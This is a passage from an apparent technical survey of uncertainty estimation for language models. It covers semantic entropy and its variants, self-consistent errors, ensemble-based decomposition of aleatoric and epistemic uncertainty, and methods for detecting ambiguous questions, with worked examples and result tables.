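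These results are for models from 2023. Farquhar and colleagues intend the method to detect what they call confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw would produce a different answer. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring one. The researchers do not expect the method to detect errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. Their test still counted those errors, so the 0.790 figure includes mistakes that the method could not have caught.

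### Similarity in degrees

A yes-or-no decision about whether two answers mean the same thing is sometimes too strict. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the answers fell into separate clusters. The semantic entropy was therefore high even though the answers did not contradict each other.

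Lin, Trivedi and Sun replaced clusters with degrees of similarity. In the form that McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) give in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, the method takes the entailment probability $a_{ij}$ from answer $i$ to answer $j$ and averages the two directions:

$$w_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} + a_{ji}}{2}$$

These similarities form a network of $n$ answers. From it the method computes a matrix called the normalised Laplacian, whose eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$ reflect how the answers group together. The uncertainty score is

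$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(0,\, 1 - \lambda_i)$$

If the answers fall into perfectly separate groups, each group contributes one eigenvalue of 0 and all the others are 1, so $U$ is the number of groups. If the groups are not perfectly separate, $U$ can be fractional. For two answers with similarity $w$, $U$ is $2/(1+w)$, which is 1 for identical meanings and 2 for unrelated ones. If the date in the BSkyB example entails the year with probability 1 and the year entails the date with probability 0, then $w$ is 0.5 and $U$ is 1.33, whereas counting the answers as separate meanings would give 2.

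Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues proposed, also starts from graded similarities. It turns them into a matrix whose eigenvalues sum to one and takes the entropy of those eigenvalues. For two answers with similarity 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25, and the entropy is 0.56. Two identical answers would give an entropy of 0, and two unrelated answers would give 0.69.

Semantic density scores a particular answer by how much of the sampled probability lies close to it in meaning. In the example about France, "Paris" would get a high score and "London" a low one. Semantic entropy is computed for the question as a whole, so it is 0.33 whichever answer the user sees. Semantic density is therefore more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the answer on the screen.

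### Meanings that the sample misses

Ten samples often miss some of the meanings a model could produce, so discrete semantic entropy tends to be too low. McCabe and colleagues compare this to a problem in ecology, where researchers count the species in a small sample and want to know how many more there are. They use an old estimate for this, which relies on singletons, the species seen only once. If $n$ answers contain $k$ meanings and $f_1$ of these occur only once, the estimated total number of meanings is

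$$\widehat{|S|} = \frac{k\,n}{n - f_1}$$

Suppose ten answers fall into clusters of six, two, one and one. Two of the four meanings appear only once, so the estimated number of meanings is 4 × 10 / (10 − 2), or five, and the sample probably missed one. Correcting for this raises the entropy from 1.09 to 1.42.

The estimate is undefined when all ten answers differ, because its denominator is zero. McCabe and colleagues use the graded measure $U$ in that case, and otherwise take the larger of the two estimates. They tested this correction on five post-trained models of 3.8 to 12 billion parameters and four question sets, using an estimate from 100 samples to approximate the true semantic entropy. With ten samples, the corrected estimate was closer to the 100-sample estimate than the uncorrected one was for every model and dataset. The difference was largest on biomedical questions, some of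 which have up to 15 reference answers. For Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters, the mean squared error on these questions fell from 1.79 to 0.69.

A more accurate estimate of the entropy does not necessarily detect errors better. McCabe and colleagues also ranked the methods by how well they detected wrong answers. The top three were kernel language entropy, $U$ and their own estimate of the number of meanings, and the data did not clearly separate them. All three ranked above every version of semantic entropy, including the corrected one. For detecting wrong answers, a rough count of the meanings a model might express was therefore at least as useful as an estimate of how it divides its probability among them.

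Another method deliberately searches for the missing meanings. Aichberger and colleagues begin with one answer and use the entailment model to find the words whose replacement would change its meaning most. They substitute likely alternatives for these words and let the language model complete the sentence. This produces rare meanings far more often than ordinary sampling, so they weight each answer by its normal probability divided by its probability under the new procedure. For example, an answer with a normal probability of 0.02 and a probability of 0.5 under the new procedure counts as 0.04 of a sample. On question-answering tasks, they report better error detection than earlier methods with less computation.

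### What it costs

Semantic entropy with ten samples requires ten generated answers in addition to the one the user sees, plus entailment checks between the ten. If all ten agree, the program makes nine comparisons, each in two directions, for a total of 18 checks. If they all differ, it makes up to 90. Kuhn and colleagues consider this a small addition because their entailment model has only 1.5 billion parameters. The checks take more computation when a large model such as GPT-3.5 makes them.

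The number of answers matters more, especially for models that write long reasoning before they answer. With a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer, eight answers can use up to 262,144 tokens for one question.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get a similar score from one answer. Semantic entropy probes, which Han, Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2024, are small classifiers that read a language model's hidden state, the list of numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers compute semantic entropy in the usual way for a set of questions and train the probe to predict whether it is high or low, so nobody has to mark the answers as right or wrong. The trained probe needs only one pass through the model. *Semantic Token Clustering for Efficient Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids training a probe. It groups the tokens in the vocabulary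 by meaning in advance and, at each step of a single answer, adds up the probabilities of tokens in the same group. This handles synonyms but can miss that two sentences with different structures mean the same thing.

A probe trained to predict semantic entropy also learns to miss the errors that semantic entropy misses. If a model repeats a wrong answer in all ten samples, the entropy is low, so the probe is trained to predict low entropy for that question even though the answer is wrong.

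### The same wrong answer every time

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied this problem directly. They call an error self-consistent if the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at a temperature of 0.5 all mean the same as that answer. For each of four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, they built two test sets from the same kind of questions. One contained right answers and self-consistent errors, while the other contained right answers and errors that varied between samples. These are the AUROC values for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on SciQ, a set of science questions:

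| Method | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Average token log probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| The same, combined with a second model's hidden states | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy did no better on the other models or on TriviaQA. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across all eight combinations, compared with 0.82 to 0.92 on other errors.

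Semantic entropy fails on self-consistent errors almost entirely because of how these errors are defined. A self-consistent error has an entropy of about zero, and no right answer can have less. If 80% of the right answers also have zero entropy and the rest have more, the AUROC is 0.40, because ties count as half and every remaining pair is in the wrong order. It is more informative that all the other methods also did worse on these errors, even the classifiers trained on answers marked right or wrong.

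Tan and colleagues also counted the errors of models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. As models grow, sampling therefore misses a larger share of their errors.

Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5 with 14 billion repeated a wrong answer. This is why Tan and colleagues' second model helps. It takes the question and the first model's answer as input, and a classifier trained on its hidden states contributes to the final score. Some of the benefit probably comes from using a more knowledgeable model. When the first model had only 7 billion parameters and the second was Qwen2.5 with 72 billion, the best combination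 did not use the first model's hidden states at all.

A model's hidden state may contain signs of uncertainty that its answers do not show. In an example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026), all the sampled answers to a maths question agree on a wrong result, but the hidden state resembles those of uncertain cases. This is only one example, from a model with just half a billion parameters, but it is consistent with the better results of the trained classifiers in the table.

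### Reasoning makes wrong answers coincide

Tan and colleagues leave open what causes self-consistent errors. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, a preprint from September, tested one possible influence, the chain of reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. These models usually also differ from other models in their training, so comparing the two kinds does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen3 avoids this problem because a setting turns its reasoning on or off without changing the model's weights. Althoubi tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, each with reasoning on and off, and four other models as a wider check. Each of these eight configurations answered 1,171 problems eight times, for a total of 74,944 answers.

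The main measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If $n$ of the eight answers are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the measure is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

With five wrong answers, of which three say 12, one says 7 and one says 9, it is 3 × 2 / (5 × 4), or 0.3. The answers were numbers or option letters, so a program could compare them exactly and entailment errors played no part. These are the averages with reasoning off and on:

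| Benchmark | 8 billion, off | 8 billion, on | 32 billion, off | 32 billion, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition maths) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition maths) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, 4 options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (mixed subjects, 10 options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

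In all ten comparisons, wrong answers matched each other more often when the models used reasoning. Several of the differences are small enough to be chance, so the evidence is that all ten go in the same direction. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the problems they still got wrong might be ones with a tempting wrong answer, which could explain the increase. Althoubi therefore repeated the analysis on problems where the models gave at least two wrong answers both with and without reasoning. The comparison with the largest difference, AMC with 32 billion parameters, had too few such problems to include. In the other nine, wrong answers still matched more often with reasoning, and the median increase was 0.12, compared with 0.13 in the original analysis.

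Majority voting, in which a program samples several answers and returns the most common one, should work less well when wrong answers coincide. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14% on average, and voting matters most on these problems. The two effects seem roughly to cancel, since voting among eight answers instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 in both reasoning and non-reasoning models.

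Althoubi also tested whether giving more weight to confident answers could improve the vote. Across 280 combinations of seven weighting methods, eight models or settings and five benchmarks, none was significantly better than plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, five looked significant, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes picked the same answer in 98.5% of cases, so weighting could rarely help or harm.

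Despite this result, confidence scores can still help decide which questions to send to a person. That task requires a score that separates easy questions from hard ones, whereas voting requires one that separates right from wrong answers to the same question. Agreement among the eight answers still separated easy questions from hard ones well. With reasoning on, its AUROC was above 0.91 on MATH-500 and above 0.80 on the other benchmarks for both sizes of Qwen3. The AUROC was slightly higher with reasoning off.

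### The charge that these methods only cluster outputs

Chen, Da and colleagues argue in *Position* (ICML 2026) that mainstream uncertainty methods for language models are just unsupervised clustering. Clustering algorithms group data without knowing the right labels, so a tight cluster shows only that its members are similar. Semantic entropy clusters answers explicitly, while the graded measure $U$ does so implicitly because it uses the same mathematics as a standard clustering algorithm. In their example, a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia three times out of three, and a method that measures only agreement gives this wrong answer full confidence.

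Critics also object that the scores depend on settings nobody can justify, such as the temperature or the threshold for entailment. At a temperature near zero, all samples are the same, so the AUROC falls to 0.5. At less extreme settings, Kuhn and colleagues found that the temperature made a significant difference, but Farquhar and colleagues report that their version was not particularly sensitive to how they sampled.

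Different methods also flag different questions. Chen and colleagues compared the 10% of questions that semantic entropy and $U$ rated most uncertain, using one model and one set of science questions. The overlap they report implies that the two methods shared about 24% of their flagged questions, compared with 10% for two random selections. Switching methods would therefore change most of the questions sent to human checkers. The comparison does not show which method is right more often.

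The criticism is weaker for methods that don't compare samples. Chen and colleagues extend it to asking a model whether its answer is true, because the hidden states for high and low scores form separate groups. But the score is computed from the hidden state, so we should expect some separation whether or not the score tracks the truth. They exempt perplexity because it involves no clusters. Yet average token log probability, which is perplexity on another scale, also did poorly on Tan and colleagues' self-consistent errors. The problem therefore comes more from relying on the model's own output without an outside check of its truth than from clustering.

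Defenders of these methods can reply that consistency predicts many errors in practice, as the AUROC of 0.79 in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment shows. Chen and colleagues answer that easy cases dominate such averages and hide the confident errors that matter most. These claims can both be true, because the AUROC for a mixture of errors is the average of the values for each kind, weighted by how common they are. Tan and colleagues' figures are 0.46 for self-consistent errors and 0.88 for the rest. With those figures, a model whose errors are 20% self-consistent would have a respectable-looking AUROC of 0.80, even though the method doesn't help detect that fifth of the errors. If 60% were self-consistent, the AUROC would be 0.63.

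Agreement is therefore less useful when more of a model's errors are self-consistent, and that share differs between models and tasks. Anyone with a few hundred marked answers can estimate it by checking how often the model is wrong when all its samples agree. Althoubi cites an extreme case from a study by Ding, in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the difficult science questions where more than 80% of its samples agreed. That figure is rough because the graduate students who ran the model for a course did not record its exact version.

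## Separating missing knowledge from ambiguity

Sampled answers can also mislead by disagreeing when the model has made no mistake. A model may give different answers because it is guessing, because the question can be read in two ways, or because several answers are right. Goloburda and colleagues point out that each case calls for a different response. The model should abstain or look the answer up if it is guessing, ask the user what they mean if the question is ambiguous, and give any of the right answers if there are several.

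A single predictive distribution does not separate missing knowledge from ambiguity, just as it could not distinguish the coin toss from the unfamiliar animal. For classifiers and regressors, researchers usually separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several models.

### Several networks instead of one

*Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2017) trains the same network several times, typically five. Each copy starts from different random weights and goes through the training data in a different order. The ensemble's prediction is the average of their predictions. Where there is plenty of training data, the networks mostly agree because they all fit the same examples. Far from the data, no examples constrain them to agree, so their disagreement serves as an estimate of epistemic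 uncertainty.

An ensemble of five networks takes five times as much computation to train and run as a single network. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2016) presents Monte Carlo dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units at every training step to reduce overfitting. Developers normally stop using it once training ends, but Monte Carlo dropout keeps it on, runs the same input many times and treats each run as the prediction of a slightly different network. The paper shows that this approximates Bayesian inference, which would average over all possible weights according to how well they fit the data. The method needs no extra training, but the amount of disagreement between runs depends partly on the share of units switched off, which the developer chooses.

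Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested both methods and several others on inputs that differed from the training data. They rotated and shifted handwritten digits, and damaged photographs with blur, noise and similar effects at five levels of severity. Every method's uncertainty estimates got worse as the inputs moved further from the training data. Good calibration on ordinary test images was a poor guide to calibration on damaged ones. Rescaling a single network's logits to fit held-out data worked well on ordinary images but did worse than some other methods on badly damaged ones. Deep ensembles did best on most measures, and about five networks gave most of the benefit.

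### Dividing the total into two parts

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ networks, and network $m$ gives label $k$ the probability $p_{mk}$. The average over networks is $\bar p_k$, and the total uncertainty is the entropy of this average. Since $\bar p_k$ is itself the mean of the $p_{mk}$, the total can be written as

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_k \bar p_k \log \bar p_k = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{mk}\log \bar p_k$$

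Subtracting the networks' average entropy leaves the part that comes from disagreement:

$$H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{mk}\log\frac{p_{mk}}{\bar p_k}$$

The right-hand side is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the networks from their mean. It is zero when all the networks agree and positive otherwise. It is also called mutual information, because it measures how much one would learn about the label by knowing which network is right. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the standard decomposition, with the average entropy as the aleatoric part and the disagreement as the epistemic part.

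Suppose one classifier gives a picture probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and another gives the reverse. Their average prediction is fifty-fifty, so the total entropy is 0.693 nats. Each classifier alone has an entropy of 0.325, and the remaining 0.368 comes from their disagreement. If both classifiers had predicted fifty-fifty, the total would be the same, but none of it would come from disagreement. More training pictures might help in the first case, while in the second the picture may be too blurred to tell which animal it shows.

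For regressors, the same idea applies to the variance. If network $m$ predicts a bell curve with mean $\mu_m$ and variance $\sigma_m^2$, its average squared value is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. The variance of the combined prediction is the average squared value minus the square of the average $\bar\mu$:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{total}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2) - \bar\mu^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sigma_m^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^2$$

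Suppose two regressors predict means of 10 and 14, each with a variance of 1. Their combined mean is 12. Each regressor's mean is 2 away from it, so their disagreement contributes 2² = 4 to a total variance of 5. The remaining 1 is the noise that both regressors predict even if their means are right.

### Doubts about the division

Researchers disagree about whether these two parts really measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. One problem is deciding which predictions should represent total ignorance. If a large ensemble's probabilities for "cat" are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the disagreement is only 0.19, because many of the networks give probabilities well away from 0 and 1. The other 0.50 counts as aleatoric. If half the networks give "cat" a probability of 1 and the other half give "dog" a probability of 1, the disagreement is 0.69, the highest possible value for two labels.

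In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2023) object that an ensemble with evenly spread predictions should have a higher epistemic score than one split into two opposed groups, because the even spread reflects less knowledge. In *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) trace the conflict to different definitions of epistemic uncertainty. The evenly spread ensemble has the most if the term means the range of models that remain possible, while the split ensemble has the most if it means the disagreement among those models.

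The aleatoric part is an average of the networks' noise estimates, which are unreliable for inputs the networks have learned little about. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) compared many such methods on image classification in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* and found that the aleatoric and epistemic estimates tend to rise and fall together. An ensemble's disagreement is still useful for flagging unfamiliar inputs, but it's risky to conclude from low disagreement that more data would not help.

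### Substitutes for an ensemble of language models

Training a large language model five times is too expensive for nearly everyone, so researchers vary something else and measure how much the answers change.

An ensemble of adapters comes closest to a deep ensemble. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train for a particular task while leaving the model's original weights unchanged. *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles* (Balabanov and Linander) trains several adapters for the same model and compares their predictions. This requires access to the model's weights, which many companies do not provide.

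Comparing different language models requires only their answers. *Uncovering Confident Failures* defines epistemic uncertainty as the gap between how similar a model's answers are to one another and how similar they are to the answers of other models of about the same size. If one model always names Sydney as the capital of Australia and another always names Canberra, then on a scale from 0 to 1, each model's answers have a similarity of 1 to one another and 0 to the other model's, so the gap is 1. Adding this gap to the usual measure of self-consistency improved error detection across a range of models and tasks, most clearly where there was close to one right answer.

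Another approach keeps the model fixed and varies the question. In *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask a language model to write several clarified versions of the user's question and collect answers to each. In an example from Walha and colleagues, the question is who has won the most World Series in baseball. One clarification asks about teams and another about players. If the model always answers "the New York Yankees" to the first and "Yogi Berra" to the second, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it due to the ambiguity of the question.

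The calculation is the same as for an ensemble, but the aleatoric and epistemic labels are swapped. Disagreement between clarifications counts as aleatoric uncertainty because it comes from the question, and the uncertainty that remains after clarification counts as epistemic. For example, two networks that predict 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 have 0.37 of epistemic uncertainty, but if one model gives those predictions for two clarifications, the 0.37 is aleatoric.

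Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, keep the model and the question fixed and check whether one answer influences the next. Two coins illustrate the reasoning. One is fair, and the other has either two heads or two tails, but nobody has checked which. Only the trick coin involves missing knowledge, yet a single toss of either coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats. The fair coin's first toss gives no information about the second, so the mutual information between them is 0. The trick coin's first toss determines every later one, so the mutual information between two tosses is 0.69 nats.

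To apply this to a language model, researchers put an earlier answer into the prompt and ask again. If the new answers depend strongly on the earlier one, the model probably lacks the relevant knowledge. This assumes that the prompt does not easily change the answers of a model that has the right knowledge. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2026) calls this assumption unrealistic, citing research on how models behave when a prompt conflicts with what they learned in training.

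Every method is blind to errors that come from whatever it holds fixed:

| Method | What varies | What stays fixed | Errors it cannot detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Starting weights, order of the data | Training data, design of the network | Errors that all the networks learn from the data |
| Adapters | Added weights | Original weights | Errors that every adapter inherits from the original model |
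| Different language models | The whole model | The question, much of the training text | Misconceptions that the models share |
| Clarified questions | The wording | The model | Wrong answers that the model gives consistently to each clarification |
| Repeated prompting | Earlier answers in the prompt | The model and the question | Wrong answers that the model keeps regardless of the prompt |

Two of the substitutes also mistake variety for missing knowledge when a clear question has several right answers. If one model usually answers "camel" and another "scorpion" when asked for an example of a desert animal, comparing the models counts the difference as missing knowledge. The clarification method also counts variety in the answers as epistemic, because the question needs no clarifying and all the variety remains after clarification.

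### Why spread misleads when several answers are right

Suppose a model asked for a desert animal names four suitable ones with a probability of 0.25 each. The entropy is

$$-4 \times 0.25 \log 0.25 = 1.39$$

If the model is asked where an obscure painter was born and guesses four wrong towns with a probability of 0.25 each, the entropy is again 1.39. Grouping the answers by meaning does not distinguish the two cases, because the four animals differ in meaning, as do the four towns. The probability of a single answer does not distinguish them either, since its negative logarithm is also 1.39 in both cases.

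Tomov and colleagues developed a theory of when spread is a good guide to missing knowledge. They assume that each question has a true distribution $p^*$ over answers and compare it with the model's distribution $p$ over meaning clusters:

$$\underbrace{-\sum_k p^*_k\log p_k}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\sum_k p^*_k\log\frac{p^*_k}{p_k}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

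Epistemic uncertainty is then the KL divergence of the model's distribution from the true one. In the desert example, it is zero if the four animals are equally common answers. For the painter, it is infinite because the model gives the right town zero probability.

If only one answer is right, the aleatoric part is zero and the epistemic part is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives the right answer. High entropy then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. With two possible answers, for instance, an entropy of at least 0.50 means that neither has a probability above 0.80, so the epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\log 0.80$, or 0.22.

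Low entropy does not guarantee low epistemic uncertainty, because a model can be confidently wrong. But a model with a low average loss cannot be confidently wrong often. A model that puts 99% of its probability on a wrong answer has a loss of at least $-\log 0.01$, or 4.6, on that question. If its average loss over all questions is 0.2, at most 0.2/4.6, or about 4%, of its predictions can be such errors. If half of its predictions are this confident, at least 91% of those are right. The guarantee is weak for a model with many self-consistent errors, since they raise the average loss.

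Neither result holds when several answers may be right. The model that gives four answers a probability of 0.25 each has an epistemic uncertainty of 0 if all four are right and equally common, but 1.39 if only one is right. The distribution is the same in both cases, so no formula computed from it alone, such as entropy or the number of clusters, can tell them apart.

Tomov and colleagues extend the argument to ensembles. The 0.9/0.1 and 0.1/0.9 classifiers average to fifty-fifty. If the true distribution is also fifty-fifty, the averaged prediction has no error, but the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty is still 0.37. A defender of ensembles could reply that disagreement is meant to measure doubt about which network is right, not the error of the average, and that this doubt is real even when the errors cancel.

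### Testing against known answer distributions

To test the theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known distribution of right answers. They took questions with several answers from two existing datasets, MAQA and AmbigQA, and counted how often English Wikipedia mentions each answer alongside the question's subject. They used an entailment model to check that the passages stated the fact. For a question about one essential component of the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives a distribution of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. The resulting datasets, MAQA* and AmbigQA*, contain 468 and 2,553 questions. Counts from a different text collection produced similar distributions for most questions.

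They tested base and post-trained versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters and used the three models together as an ensemble. The measure is the probability that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the higher epistemic uncertainty. As with the AUROC, 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range over the six models, with TriviaQA representing questions that have one right answer:

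| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Sequence probability | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Repeated prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Disagreement between the three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Small network trained on hidden states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Every method did much worse on questions with several answers. Disagreement between models was among the best methods on TriviaQA but no better than chance on MAQA*. Repeated prompting did no better than semantic entropy, although it was designed for questions with several right answers. On the questions with the most varied answers, several scores indicated more uncertainty when the model was closer to the truth, because a model with widely spread answers is close to the truth on such questions, while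 one that always gives the same answer is far from it.

These results depend on treating Wikipedia frequencies as the truth. A model that names "oxygen" as part of the fire triangle 98% of the time, and "heat" and "fuel" 1% of the time each, is always right. But its epistemic uncertainty by this measure is about 2.2, because it gives two of the three right answers too rarely. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies even with unlimited data. The experiment therefore shows that uncertainty scores measure distance from a particular distribution poorly. Someone who needs one right answer cares more about whether the scores still detect wrong answers.

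### Testing against right and wrong answers

Goloburda and colleagues address this second question. They used GPT-5 to rewrite MAQA questions into sets of three, which people then checked and corrected, leaving 539 sets. In each set, one question has a single right answer (for example, which club was the first to win the European Cup, the Cup Winners' Cup and the UEFA Cup). Another has several right answers (for example, a request to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War). The third is too vague to answer (for example, which club was the first to win "all three of those tournaments"). GPT-5 also graded the answers and agreed with a human annotator on at least 98% of a sample. For vague questions, only a request for clarification or a refusal to answer counted as right.

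They compared 16 methods on five post-trained models. All 16 had a lower average PRR when several answers were right, and also when vague questions were mixed in. These are the averages for four of the methods:

| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus vague questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
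| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

The PRR of semantic entropy fell from 0.589 on questions with one right answer to 0.429 on questions with several, still well above the 0 expected from random rejection. Verbalised confidence, which the model states as a number when asked, fell much further, from 0.611 to 0.262. Semantic density was the best method for questions with one right answer but only average for questions with several, where the other right answers count against the given one.

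The averages hide large differences between models:

| Model | Semantic entropy, one right answer | Semantic entropy, several | Verbalised confidence, one right answer | Verbalised confidence, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.427 | 0.201 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.338 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.572 | 0.400 |
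| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.764 | 0.076 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.855 | 0.295 |

For semantic entropy, nearly nine tenths of the average fall comes from Llama 3.3 and GPT-4.1. One possible reason is that these models can give more of the right answers, so more of the variation in their answers is harmless. They also make few mistakes. GPT-4.1 was wrong on only 28 of the questions with one right answer and 44 of those with several, so its figures are rough. Verbalised confidence got worse on all five models, which makes that result more convincing, but it is less clear why having several right answers should make a model's stated confidence worse.

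Vague questions cause the opposite problem: uncertainty scores are too low because the models usually pick one interpretation and stick to it instead of spreading their answers. Gemma 3's answers to vague questions had lower uncertainty scores than its wrong answers to clear ones. Three of the five models never asked for clarification, and the highest rate was 3.5%. However, the prompt told the models to provide only the answer, which discourages clarifying questions, so the low rates may reflect the instructions as much as the models.

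An earlier study was more favourable to methods based on spread. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) reports that Yang, Yoo and Lee, who created MAQA, found that entropy and consistency remained reliable when questions had several answers. But Yang, Yoo and Lee had asked the models to list all the right answers at once. A model that knows all four desert animals on a list can then give the same full list every time, so the existence of several right answers is no longer mistaken for uncertainty. Where an application allows it, asking for all the answers may be simpler than correcting the score afterwards.

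### Attempts at a remedy

Most remedies proposed in 2026 deal with vague questions. Walha and colleagues keep the clarification method but use an entropy based on degrees of similarity, much like kernel language entropy. They divide this entropy in the same way as Hou and colleagues.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that a question's ambiguity can be detected from its interpretations, without answering them. If each interpretation has a different answer, counting the answers adds no information. If the model doesn't know the subject, it may give the same guess for every interpretation, which hides the ambiguity. And if it answers two equivalent clarifications differently, the question looks ambiguous when it is not. Ambiguity also shouldn't depend on which model answers the question, but when they kept the clarifications the same and used a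 smaller model to answer, AUROC for detecting ambiguity on AmbigQA fell by up to 4.2 percentage points.

Their own method generates clarifications, groups those with the same meaning and takes the entropy over the groups. In a further step, a language model estimates how likely each interpretation is. A question about the face on the ten-dollar bill, for example, might refer to the American, Canadian or Australian bill. With equal weights, the entropy is 1.10, but it falls to 0.64 if the American bill has a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each.

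Averaged over three benchmarks and up to three models, this version separated vague from clear questions with an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.61 for the better of the two methods that use answers. It also generated 4 to 26 times fewer tokens. Most of the improvement came from a benchmark on translating questions into database queries, where one meaning can have many correct queries. On AmbigQA, the difference was negligible. In the same comparison, Walha and colleagues' method beat Hou and colleagues' in only three of eight settings. Generating fewer tokens is the strongest argument for leaving out the answers, because an AUROC of 0.63 is too low to decide reliably when to ask the user for clarification. Nahum and colleagues also exclude clear questions with several right answers from their method's scope.

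A system that does ask for clarification must identify which phrases to ask about. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) measures how much each phrase contributes to a question's vagueness. In "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", for example, both "tallest building" and "the city" could be unclear. Suppose clarifying only the building reduces the entropy by 0.3, clarifying only the city reduces it by 0.5, and clarifying both reduces it by 0.6. The building's contribution is 0.3 if it is clarified first and 0.1 if it is clarified second, for an average of 0.2. The city's average is 0.4, and the two add up to the full 0.6. These averages are called Shapley values. The method needs answers for every combination of clarifications, so the computation grows quickly with the number of unclear phrases.

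Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Ambiguity*, try to detect vague medical questions before the model answers. For example, someone asking whether they can take ibuprofen for pain might not mention their age or other symptoms. A small classifier uses the model's hidden state after the question to judge whether it is vague and, if so, triggers a request for details. They report that accuracy improved by an average of 9.48% across four models, relative to the methods they compared. They created training data by having a language model rewrite clear exam questions into vague ones, so the classifier may partly recognise the style of the rewriting. Staliūnaitė and colleagues raise a similar concern about another study that compared original questions with clarified versions.

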